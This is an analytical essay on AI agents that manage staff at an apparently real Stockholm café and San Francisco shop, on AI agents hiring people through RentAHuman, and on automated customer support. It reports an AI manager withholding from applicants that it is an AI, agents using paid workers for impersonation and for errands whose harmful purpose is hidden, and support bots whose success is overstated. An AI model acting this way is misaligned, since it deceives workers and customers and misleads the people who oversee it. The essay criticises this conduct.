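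An AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm where human baristas make the coffee. Mona secured permits, found suppliers and recruited staff. Daily Sabah reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, so the early balance is weak evidence of whether the café can support itself.

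Customers who look around the café seem likely to realise that its manager is an AI, although Business Today (2026) suggests that most have no idea. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* describes a large screen showing the café's finances and a telephone for talking to Mona. Andon Market has a similar screen, and the lab publishes the shop's figures, models and prompts online. Neither business hides its AI manager from customers the way the Seoul robot company hid its human operators.

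### From job advert to rota

Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students, who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. The Next Web quotes Luna as saying that being AI-operated is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

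That explanation makes the omission worse. If Luna expected good applicants to drop out on learning who the manager was, it was withholding something that mattered to their decision, and an applicant who doesn't know to ask is not bargaining on the equal terms that Wertheimer's test requires. The practical harm was probably small, since a new employee would soon find out and could leave. Andon Labs itself disclosed the problem in *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, as one of the failures the experiment revealed.

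Luna pays one employee, a man, $24 an hour and paid two women $22, with no benefits. When The New York Times asked about the difference, Luna said he had more experience. He is the shop's lead clerk, so the explanation is plausible, and three people are far too few to show a pattern. But this does not show how Luna set the rates, because a language model can produce a reasonable justification for a decision afterwards, whatever led to it.

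The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. A likely reason is that a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to keep older material in files and search for it when it becomes relevant. If the agent doesn't search, or the search fails, it has to act without that material.

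Luna can also watch the shop through its cameras, and the OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) treats its surveillance of the staff as a harm. Luna sometimes misinterprets the images. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the lead clerk, Felix, to pick it up. The mistake is harmless because Felix can ignore it, but it would be less so if the same software were counting how often he failed to tidy the floor.

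Felix ignores other instructions too. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes stays where he is so the shop floor is not left unattended. Luna's original plan had no price tags, so customers would have had to phone it about every price. The staff overrode this and labelled the goods themselves. Felix told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that keeps a checklist. But he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when people need time off. Felix therefore does part of the work of managing Andon Market, including correcting Luna's mistakes, for a clerk's wage.

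### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The lab believed this was the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written a staff handbook that set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. The lab said the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

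The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. The handbook required a formal warning at that point, unless some of the late arrivals were excused or the shifts were spread over more than a month. Luna instead kept forgiving the lateness. The Next Web says Luna gave progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action.

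According to Barmann, Luna agreed to the employee's request to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, the employee announced a second trip, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

The lab eventually asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the lab, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

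The lab noticed the problem, asked whether the employee should stay, and asked again when Luna's first answer was milder. A manager whose owners ask twice about someone's suitability can usually guess what they want, and language models tend to pick up such hints too. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the lab's admission that Luna "needed a nudge". "AI fires human" is therefore a poor description of what happened. The lab's claim that Luna recommended a dismissal, and that the recommendation led to one, is better supported.

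The decision looks defensible. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable and strange to work with, which gives the lab's account some independent support. The process was less fair, because forgetful software can harm workers by being lenient as well as by being strict. An employee whose boss forgives lateness for weeks may reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter much, and Luna's forgetting delayed the formal warning that would have corrected that impression.

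According to The Star, Andon Labs also replayed the case with other AI models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is evidence that the outcome was not peculiar to one model. But a replay that starts from an assembled file tests whether a model will recommend dismissal when asked. Luna's main failure came earlier, when it failed for weeks to detect that there was an issue to consider.

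The comparison is also weak evidence about whether AI managers would be harsh. Most human managers would dismiss somebody who was late for three-quarters of their shifts, and Petersson thinks they would have done it much sooner. A better test would be whether stronger models are also quicker to dismiss someone in a less clear-cut case, such as a good worker who is often late because of a sick child. Petersson does worry about harsh AI managers. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

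After the dismissal, Luna hurried to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview. The lab thought the candidate might be underqualified as well as unreliable.

### Night messages and an easy job

The clearest staff complaints come from Grzelczak, a barista in Stockholm. He told AFP that Mona, the café's AI manager, messages him at all hours, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for the café's purchases himself. He also said that the salary is good. He thinks the café does not respect his right to disconnect from work at all, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, which carries the AFP report.

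These complaints have different causes. A human manager has to sleep, which gives the staff some peace. An agent never stops, so its staff get that peace only if somebody writes a rule, such as one requiring Mona to hold messages until morning. The forgotten holidays look like the same memory failure that lost Luna's rota and handbook. Asking a barista to pay for supplies is a more familiar unfairness. Even if the café pays him back promptly, he is lending money to his employer, and it is awkward to refuse a boss who decides his shifts.

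Hanna Petersson, from the lab's technical team, told AFP that examining such issues is part of the experiment. She thought Mona had done well on pay and benefits, and said the lab would have stepped in if the salary had been poor. Her answer is reassuring about the salary but less so about the night messages, because the lab knew of them and could have stopped them with a simple change. Agreeing to work for an AI manager does not necessarily mean agreeing to lose sleep so that researchers can see what it does.

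Some of the San Francisco staff seem happy. One part-time employee, who had been there since the opening, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He was more worried that Luna was failing to make money, which is a reasonable concern because his job depends on the shop staying open.

These reactions come from a handful of people, some of whom still worked for the company when they spoke to reporters, so they cannot show whether most people would like having an AI manager. They do suggest that the same trait can help or hurt workers depending on their position. Luna's weak supervision makes for an easy shift in a nearly empty shop, while Mona's weak memory means somebody loses a holiday.

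The lab gains data, publicity and a product to sell from these experiments. The wages at Andon Market are weak evidence of exploitation, because they are a few dollars an hour above the city's minimum wage and the staff can leave. The unpaid extras in Stockholm are stronger evidence. A barista who answers messages at night and advances money for tomatoes is doing things his salary was presumably not meant to cover.

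### Two mugs, a permit and the outsiders

Customers at Andon Market normally buy things by telephone through Luna, the AI manager, even when a clerk is present. When a reporter from SFGATE, a local news site, asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna apologised and said the shop did not sell lollipops. It recognised the order on the second try and took the payment. Paying the clerk, Felix, would have been quicker, but the reporter was not allowed to do so.

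The arrangement fails badly when Luna is unavailable. John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee could not accept cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo because nobody had given the staff authority to take payments. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. It sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and sometimes did not reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived. According to The Next Web's summary, Torous and Noorily concluded that a system can be capable without being reliable.

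This wasted a fair amount of the two customers' time, at very little loss to the shop. The employee was willing to help and knew how to sell a mug, but had no power to do it. A shop can therefore have a friendly person at the counter and still offer no recourse. The lab could easily fix this by letting staff take payments whenever Luna is offline, although this would make the shop a slightly less pure experiment.

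Mona's mistakes affected people who had never chosen to deal with the café. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". When Mona detects a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order.

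Mona also applied to the police for a permit to put tables outside, using an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that Swedes use for official business. Mona had never seen the street but included a sketch of it in the application. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about AI, objected to this part of the experiment in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). He finds the stories amusing until the agents waste the time of people who have not opted in. He considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" and wants a human operator to check outgoing actions that affect others.

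One could reasonably reply that people who open cafés also send the police bad drawings and make panicked calls to suppliers, and nobody calls that theft. Suppliers at least earn money from Mona's orders, and each episode probably took up only a few minutes of someone's time.

A human café owner has some reason to get a drawing right, because even a bad one takes an evening to make. An AI agent can produce one in seconds, so the official who checks it does most of the work. One café's errors are a nuisance, but thousands of such agents could fill a permit office's queue. Job applicants are in a similar position, since some gave up time for an interview without knowing they were taking part in an experiment.

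Willison's remedy would also close a gap in the lab's checks. At Andon Market, people approve significant purchases, which protects the lab's money but doesn't catch an email to a supplier or a form for the police, because these cost the lab nothing. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of an experiment in autonomy, but it would take somebody only a few minutes a day to review applications to public bodies and repeated cancellations.

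More serious errors are possible in a business that serves food. An expert quoted by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, asked who would be responsible if the café had a food-safety problem.

### What the lab's protection is worth elsewhere

Andon Labs has an answer to much of this criticism. The lab, not Luna, is the legal employer of the staff at Andon Market. It signs their contracts, owes their wages, and guarantees their pay and legal protections so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. It says it steps in when an agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. It also argues that AI managers are coming anyway, and that it is better for a research lab to find and publish their failures before other companies rely on them.

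The last argument is somewhat persuasive. Most of what outsiders know about the dismissal, the undisclosed interviews and the 120 eggs comes from the lab's own posts, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have kept quiet about all three. But publishing failures also attracts attention to Andon Labs, and Barmann acknowledges that reporting on the firing helps the lab. The lab chooses what to publish, so its posts are better evidence that particular failures happen than of how often they happen.

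The other protections depend heavily on Andon Labs being an unusual company. An ordinary company that used an AI manager would also be the formal employer and would owe the same minimum wages, because the law still applies when software writes the rota. But it probably would not put the same money behind the guarantee. Andon Labs can keep paying clerks in a shop that loses money because it wants the data, whereas a shopkeeper with Luna's results would cut hours or close.

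Human review would also be weaker in a chain. In San Francisco, a lab with eight staff had only three shop employees to look after and knew that journalists would read about its actions. It could easily review one dismissal with care. A chain would buy an AI manager largely to save on human managers, so it might have one person reviewing recommendations from 200 shops. If the AI manager proposed one disciplinary measure per shop each week, a reviewer working 40 hours would have 12 minutes for each case, hardly enough to read the messages, let alone ring the employee and ask what happened.

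The reviewer would also see mainly what the agent had put in the file. At Andon Market, the lab could check Luna's recommendation against months of its own observations, and it knew that the handbook had gone missing. A reviewer at head office might see 17 late arrivals and a clear policy, but not that the manager had excused the first 12. The lab also steps in only for illegal or unethical decisions. Messages at midnight and a lost holiday request may not count as either, and the barista's complaints suggest that the lab does not step in over them.

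Staff would also lose some of their freedom to disobey. Felix can leave the electrical cover where it is because everyone involved knows that Luna makes mistakes and that the purpose of the shop is to find them. In an ordinary business, the software's record of ignored instructions could count against him. He would then have to choose between following a silly order and explaining himself to someone who had never seen the shop floor.

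Andon Labs writes in its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", and it wants to develop ways to control autonomous organisations without people supervising every step. It may be right that busy supervisors end up approving whatever they see. But it protects its own staff almost entirely through human oversight, with people setting the guarantee, watching the agents and reviewing dismissals. There is no evidence from the shop or the café that software could do that job, and Luna could not keep track of its own lateness policy.

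Other companies may soon use AI managers. In September 2026, a month after the dismissal, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent it offers to other organisations to run "any company fully autonomously". Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and the lab says it wants to see many more real-world experiments than it could run alone. Pion's customers would formally employ the staff of those businesses, and each customer would decide whether anyone guarantees the staff's pay or reads the file before a dismissal.

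## AI agents that hire people by the task

The AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm hire staff who may stay for months, but an AI agent can also hire a stranger for a single errand. The best-known marketplace for this is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. Liteplo, a software engineer, built the site in about a day and a half, using AI to write the code. One early listing offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign stating that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another asked someone to collect a registered package from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

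### From listing to payment

A worker creates a free profile with a location, a list of skills and an hourly rate. A developer connects an AI agent to the site through its API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The agent can search the profiles by place and price and message someone directly, or post a "bounty", a task listing that people apply for. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The platform holds the agent's money in escrow, so neither side can spend it during the job. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photo stamped with the time or place. If the agent accepts the proof, the platform pays the worker and keeps a cut.

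The hirer decides whether the worker gets paid. In *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman tells hirers to confirm that the worker did the task "exactly as requested" before releasing the money. If the hirer is an AI agent, a language model may make that judgement. A worker who disagrees can message the agent that rejected the work or appeal to the company. Its staff handle disputes by hand, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, which cites Wired. Y Combinator, an investor, lists a team of three in its profile *RentAHuman*. Three people would struggle to handle appeals if the site became busy.

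In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea for $270. He rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted the footage, then complained that he had worked for two days without being paid. The agent's anonymous operators told Wilkins that the money had left escrow, but that RentAHuman "barely works for human users" (*Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a ...*).

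Escrow does not protect people who do the work before the hirer accepts them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, tested this with a listing that offered to pay people to follow an Instagram page. One of the researchers applied, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The hirer gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in their sample, 35 showed no worker hired, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that this happens often. But some of those hirers may have closed listings that nobody had worked on, or paid people outside the site, so the figure does not show how many hirers got work for nothing.

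### Sign-ups and finished jobs

RentAHuman attracted workers much faster than it found work for them. According to The Daily Star's *Forget gig apps, this platform lets AI agents hire humans*, about 200,000 people signed up in the first week, and Liteplo estimated that they had completed roughly 1,000 tasks but admitted to having no precise count. By 11 March, Becher reported more than 590,000 workers and about 5,500 finished jobs. Even if every job had gone to a different person, over 99% of those registered would have had none. RentAHuman's home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but does not give the number of completed tasks.

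The site's figure for available work is also hard to interpret, because it seems to count places for workers rather than listings. On 20 February its home page advertised 12,049 bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar could retrieve only 303 listings, but these had room for exactly 12,049 workers in total, since a single listing might have places for 500 people to follow the same account. Becher's later figure of 11,300 active bounties may count places in the same way. Mehta and Deshkumar's numbers conflict, but they imply that hirers had filled only 1% to 2.5% of the places in February.

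Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, looked for work on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing. Nobody contacted him when he asked for $20 an hour, or when he cut his rate to $5. He applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, but got no reply. An agent then accepted him almost immediately to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110. He stopped replying when he learned that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup. The agent sent ten more messages within 24 hours and then wrote to his work email.

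Rogers's last attempt was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he took a taxi to collect them, but his contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. Every task he tried was advertising for AI startups. His experience is a small sample, and he could perhaps have earned $110 by delivering the flowers, but his difficulty in finding work is consistent with the platform's own figures.

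The company began earning money sooner than most of its workers. Liteplo reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. Hirers pay no subscription, but workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. If the same fees applied in February, that revenue would have come from about 2,000 people looking for work. Verification may help keep out scammers, but it also lets the company profit from people who never get a job.

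RentAHuman has since taken on larger projects. Y Combinator lists projects that include recording household chores to train robots, photographing shop interiors and finding people for a video shoot. It also describes an "AI-managed laundromat" as an operational experiment but gives no results, so the project does not yet show whether an agent can run a business with workers hired by the task.

### How many of the employers are AI agents

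The 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected are the best available evidence of who was hiring. Each poster's account code shows how the listing reached the site. People or programs posted 204 through the ordinary website, 47 through MCP and 52 through the API. The two programmatic channels, MCP and the API, account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

AI agents may have made up more or less than a third of the employers, because a person can post through an API with a short script, and the method counts an agent that operates the website as a web user. The 99 programmatic listings also came from only 28 accounts. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". That speed suggests that software submitted the listings, but somebody may have told it exactly what to post.

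People were closely involved in some of the hiring that looked autonomous. The lobster agent could not see photos or video, so its operators described them to it. After they told it that the footage left out the moment of release, it scolded the worker. According to Becher, Rogers also found that founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their startups. Other listings plainly came from people, such as a San Francisco resident who wanted someone to pick up supplements and do the laundry. Futurism reported that the task board also filled with adverts from job-seekers within a week.

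In February 2026, the visible listings probably included a few dozen AI employers at most. Agents have improved since, so the number may be higher now. But RentAHuman also advertises to human customers, who can use it to plan a sign campaign or have people test an app.

Mehta and Deshkumar also checked the listings for abuse and found six kinds: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake social media activity, getting around login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. They worked separately before comparing answers, and report agreement of 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But they also report disagreeing about 24 listings, which by the standard formula would give a lower but still reasonable score, between 0.7 and 0.8.

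The paper's breakdown by type covers 35 abusive listings, while its test of screening rules includes 51, so the abusive share was between 12% and 17%. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, were abusive. On these figures, RentAHuman does not look unusually bad. The paper's count also includes tasks that may have been harmless, such as meeting a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, or phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours.

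### Compared with ordinary gig platforms

Much of what workers might dislike about RentAHuman is standard in gig work. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* classifies workers as independent contractors, who generally lack an employee's protections. Figure Eight, a crowd-work company, makes workers responsible for their own tax and workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job. The small errand site task.coop also uses escrow, according to its *Terms of Service*.

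| Feature | RentAHuman | Ordinary platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hiring | A person or an agent; 300 of the 303 listings carried the label "human", including all 99 programmatic ones | Usually a person or company, though programs can also hire through Mechanical Turk |
| Disputed work | The hirer approves payment; staff handle disputes by hand | task.coop rules on disputes and may pay the worker if the customer stays silent |
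| Injury | The home page mentions no insurance | Figure Eight leaves workers' compensation to the worker |
| Tax | Some pay arrives in cryptocurrency, which can make it harder to report | Figure Eight leaves income tax and social security to the worker |
| Purpose of the task | Workers see the immediate instructions | Often unclear in online piecework, usually clearer for household errands |

The lack of injury cover matters more on RentAHuman because some of its jobs are physical, and a worker is more likely to be hurt releasing a lobster from a dinghy than labelling photos at home. Workers also find it harder to challenge a refusal to pay when they can't be sure who is hiring them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so an unpaid worker has to find the person or company behind it, and hirers can change their display names.

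Dispute handling would be fairly easy to improve. On KlawWorker, another site where agents hire people, a worker can ask human staff to review an agent's rejection of their work. The staff work for the platform, not an independent body, and their decision is final, but the worker knows in advance that a person will look at the case. A rule like task.coop's would also help, since a worker should not go unpaid because an agent has crashed or its operator has lost interest.

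### Errands without a visible purpose

Task workers often don't know what their work is for. The Atlantic (2018) interviewed Erica, a woman in southern Ohio whose jobs on Mechanical Turk included pressing the "z" key whenever a blue triangle appeared on her screen. She could do this without knowing why, and it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone. Real-world errands carry more risk. If a worker phones a library to ask when it closes, the answer might improve an online map or help someone who wants to know when the building is empty.

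An Iranian lawyer describes a more worrying possibility in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. Somebody who wanted to learn a person's daily routine could give that goal to an AI agent, which could divide it into small observations and assign each to a different worker. Each worker would report one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its operator would have all of them. The scenario is hypothetical, but the site already has everything needed to carry it out.

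Long before AI agents existed, people worked on parts of projects without knowing what the whole was for. A factory worker who makes bolts may never learn which machines they go into, but knows who the employer is, can ask colleagues, and has years to notice something odd. Splitting a harmful project into small tasks also used to take effort, because the organiser had to recruit and brief each helper, and any of them might ask awkward questions. An AI agent can write and post a hundred tasks in minutes, and the people who accept them need never meet.

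This weakens the worker's consent. A woman who agrees to photograph a parked car for $10 has consented to taking the photograph but not to helping a stalker, because the hirer withheld the fact that would have made her refuse. A higher fee would not solve this, since her objection would not have been about money. The car's owner has not agreed to anything, so the bargain also fails the non-worseness claim's condition that no third party ends up worse off.

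A worker can validly consent to a task without knowing everything about it. Someone who phones a library for a map company loses nothing by not knowing which company it is. Consent is undermined when the worker would have refused had they known the task's purpose, and a worker who sees only the instructions cannot tell whether they would have refused.

Platforms could screen for some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules may do worse on new ones. More importantly, a harmful job split into innocent tasks would pass, because the rules check each listing alone. A platform could instead look for several tasks about the same person or address, though an agent could avoid this by spreading the tasks over several sites.

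### The case for the work

HRD's *AI's latest side hustle* quotes Liteplo as saying he saw a chance "to provide jobs amid AI-driven unemployment". Tani argues that people would enjoy having an AI boss, since it won't yell or play office politics. Supporters can also say that the tasks are voluntary, that some pay well, and that they suit people who cannot take ordinary jobs. Gray and Suri give the example of Joan, the Mechanical Turk worker in Houston. She took up task work a year after moving in to care for her mother, who could no longer live alone after knee surgery.

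The tasks seem voluntary, at least when workers know their purpose. Rogers dropped the flower delivery, and the worst consequence was a large number of messages. People who badly need money are less free to refuse, but that is true of most jobs.

The claim about pay is weaker. The February listings offered a median of $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. These figures don't measure what workers earned for their time, which includes applying. Hirers received at least 100 applications for every place they filled. If each application took five minutes, applicants together would have spent more than eight hours for every successful hire. Dividing $25 by that time gives about $3 an hour, without counting the task itself. Erica made $4 to $5 an hour on Mechanical Turk. Some of the best pay on RentAHuman was for dishonest work, including $60 an hour to impersonate someone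 in job interviews and daily meetings.

About nine in ten of the site's listings allowed remote work, which helps people who are excluded from other jobs because they cannot easily leave home. But when the Iranian lawyer signed up, he learned that its tasks were not available in his country. He points out that people under sanctions or with poor access to banks have the most to gain from work without borders but are the least likely to be able to collect their pay. He does not want the marketplace shut down, because he thinks it is useful and the demand is real.

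## How automated support shifts work onto customers

Customers who contact an automated support line do unpaid work that the company needs, and nobody counts their hours, whereas people who run errands for AI agents at least expect payment.

Suppose a streaming service charges a customer twice for the same month. A clerk who answers her call finds her account, works out what went wrong and refunds the second charge. An automated system handles the same complaint in stages, and she does part of the clerk's job at each stage.

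The system first has to identify the customer, so she looks up her account number and enters it with a second detail, such as her postcode. The system then has to determine what she wants. *AB 1609* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, describes three kinds of chatbot that do this differently. A menu-based bot offers buttons, so she has to decide whether a double charge belongs under "billing", "payments" or "my subscription". A rule-based bot searches her message for keywords, so she may have to try several wordings. A bot built on a language model usually interprets "you charged me twice" correctly, which saves her some of this work.

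Older bots answer with stored text and newer ones write a reply, but many can only read a customer's account, not change it. Even a correct answer may therefore be instructions that the customer has to carry out herself, after judging whether they fit her case. If they don't, she rephrases the question and tries again. Amy Pollick got stuck at this stage in 2026, after hackers emptied her PayPal account of $125. The company's automated assistant could not process her request and asked if she wanted to talk to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the question. According to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), the assistant offered her a human four times but never connected her.

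The automated contact ends when the system transfers the customer or arranges a callback, or when the customer gives up. Transferred customers often have to explain everything again because the agent can't see what they told the bot. The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) advises companies to pass that information to the agent, which would save time for both the customer and the agent.

Shifting work onto customers can be fair. The committee acknowledges in its analysis that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and at any hour, and most people would rather type in an order number than wait on hold to ask about a parcel. The arrangement is unfair when customers do the work and still have the problem. Companies often fail to notice this because of how they measure success.

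### What the containment rate counts

The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not anyone solved the problem. It is popular partly because companies can easily use it to estimate savings. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) describes it as one of the industry's most common measures and quotes an estimate by the research firm Forrester that a rate of only 25% would save one organisation over $13 million in three years.

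In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers contact a company and 600 of the contacts end with the bot. The bot solves 350 of those customers' problems, and the other 250 customers give up. The company reports 60% containment, although the bot solved only 35% of the problems. If the 250 customers spent 20 minutes each, they lost about 83 hours in total, and nobody records that time. If a contact with a human costs $5, the company records a saving of $3,000, of which $1,250 comes from customers it did not help.

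Other common figures can leave out the same people. Call-centre software from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, counts a contact as abandoned only if the customer disconnects while queueing for an agent. The 250 never joined the queue, so the software would not count any of them as abandoned contacts.

| Measure | Result in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 60% | All 250 who gave up |
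| Customer confirms that the answer helped | At most 35% | Satisfied customers who leave without saying so |
| Repeat contact about the same problem | 100 failures, if 100 of the 250 try again | The 150 who never return |
| Later survey of a random sample of "contained" customers | About 58% solved | People who don't reply, or who wrongly believe the bot solved it |
| Check of the bot's promises against account records | Refunds and changes that never happened | Questions that needed no change to the account |

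Decagon, which sells support bots, concedes that loose definitions of containment count frustrated customers who leave. It recommends reclassifying a contact as unresolved if the customer gets in touch again within 24 hours. That would help, but a day is rather short, because a customer told that a refund will take five working days has no reason to come back until the following week.

Some companies pay for their bots by result, so their bill depends on what counts as a result. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, by Sher, explains the rules for Fin, a bot from the software company Intercom that costs 99 cents per resolution. If a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom counts this as an "assumed resolution" and charges for it, even if the customer left in frustration. If all 250 customers in the example left in frustration, the company would pay about $248 for failed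 conversations.

Intercom limits the problem by cancelling the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, and by charging nothing if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. But a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead presumably still counts as a success.

### How well the bots perform

Some bots have improved on measures that are harder to inflate. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on questions about a referral programme, which rewards customers for inviting friends. Their company, T-Tech, randomly assigned customers to this agent or an older scripted bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without a human was 80.8% with the new agent and 63.3% with the old bot. Repeat contact within 48 hours was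 also lower, at 28.9% against 34.1%, which suggests the new agent was not simply better at making people give up. Expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions that they checked and 25.9% of the old bot's.

If the closure and repeat-contact rates are both shares of all conversations, at least 52% of the new agent's conversations ended without an operator and without the customer returning within two days, compared with at least 29% of the old bot's. This is good evidence that the new agent was better, though only on one narrow subject. The live test included no service staffed only by humans for comparison, and nobody knows how many customers gave up for good. Stoianov and colleagues caution that closing a conversation does not necessarily mean resolving it.

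*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Some supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the rest answered every chat themselves. With the AI agent, standard chats were about 17% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same issue within a week. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

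Ratings fell further, by 0.86 points, when the AI agent finished a chat alone, although repeat contacts did not rise. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way it communicated rather than its solutions. They may be right, or some customers may have left without a solution and decided not to try again. The experiment is more than two years old, and AI agents have improved considerably since.

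Customers can also think a call succeeded when it failed. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company, with AI programs as the callers. The callers considered 2,072 calls successful, but 54% of those had failed. A caller could hear the agent say it had recorded a payment, but couldn't see whether it had recorded the right amount, or anything at all. Real customers can't see the company's records either, and may learn of a mistake only from the next bill. The failure rate on ordinary calls is probably much lower, because the study deliberately used difficult tasks.

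Surveys find mixed feelings about automated support. Half of the 3,566 customers in a 2026 Gartner survey said that companies' use of generative AI made service easier, but 87% considered the option of a human essential. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit.

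A bad experience with a chatbot seems to put customers off for a long time, since only 27% of those in Gartner's survey would try one again afterwards. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, adds that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% did. Gartner blames past failures for the gap. However, Gartner asked whether people would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, so some may not have had the option.

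Some companies have brought back human agents. According to Gizmodo, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, once claimed that its chatbots handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch and did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which agents log in from home "in an Uber-type of setup". Siemiatkowski hoped these remote agents would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents.

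Klarna's reversal was smaller than it sounded. The company still relied on thousands of people after two years of publicity about its AI, and the pilot mainly changed how it hired them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring the pilot's freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. In fact calls were rising, and the bank had to offer overtime and put team leaders back on the phones, The Market Online reports. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that their roles were not redundant, in a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. One possible reason for such a mistake is that a drop in calls soon after a bot's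 launch may mean either that it has solved customers' problems or that they haven't yet found out that it didn't.

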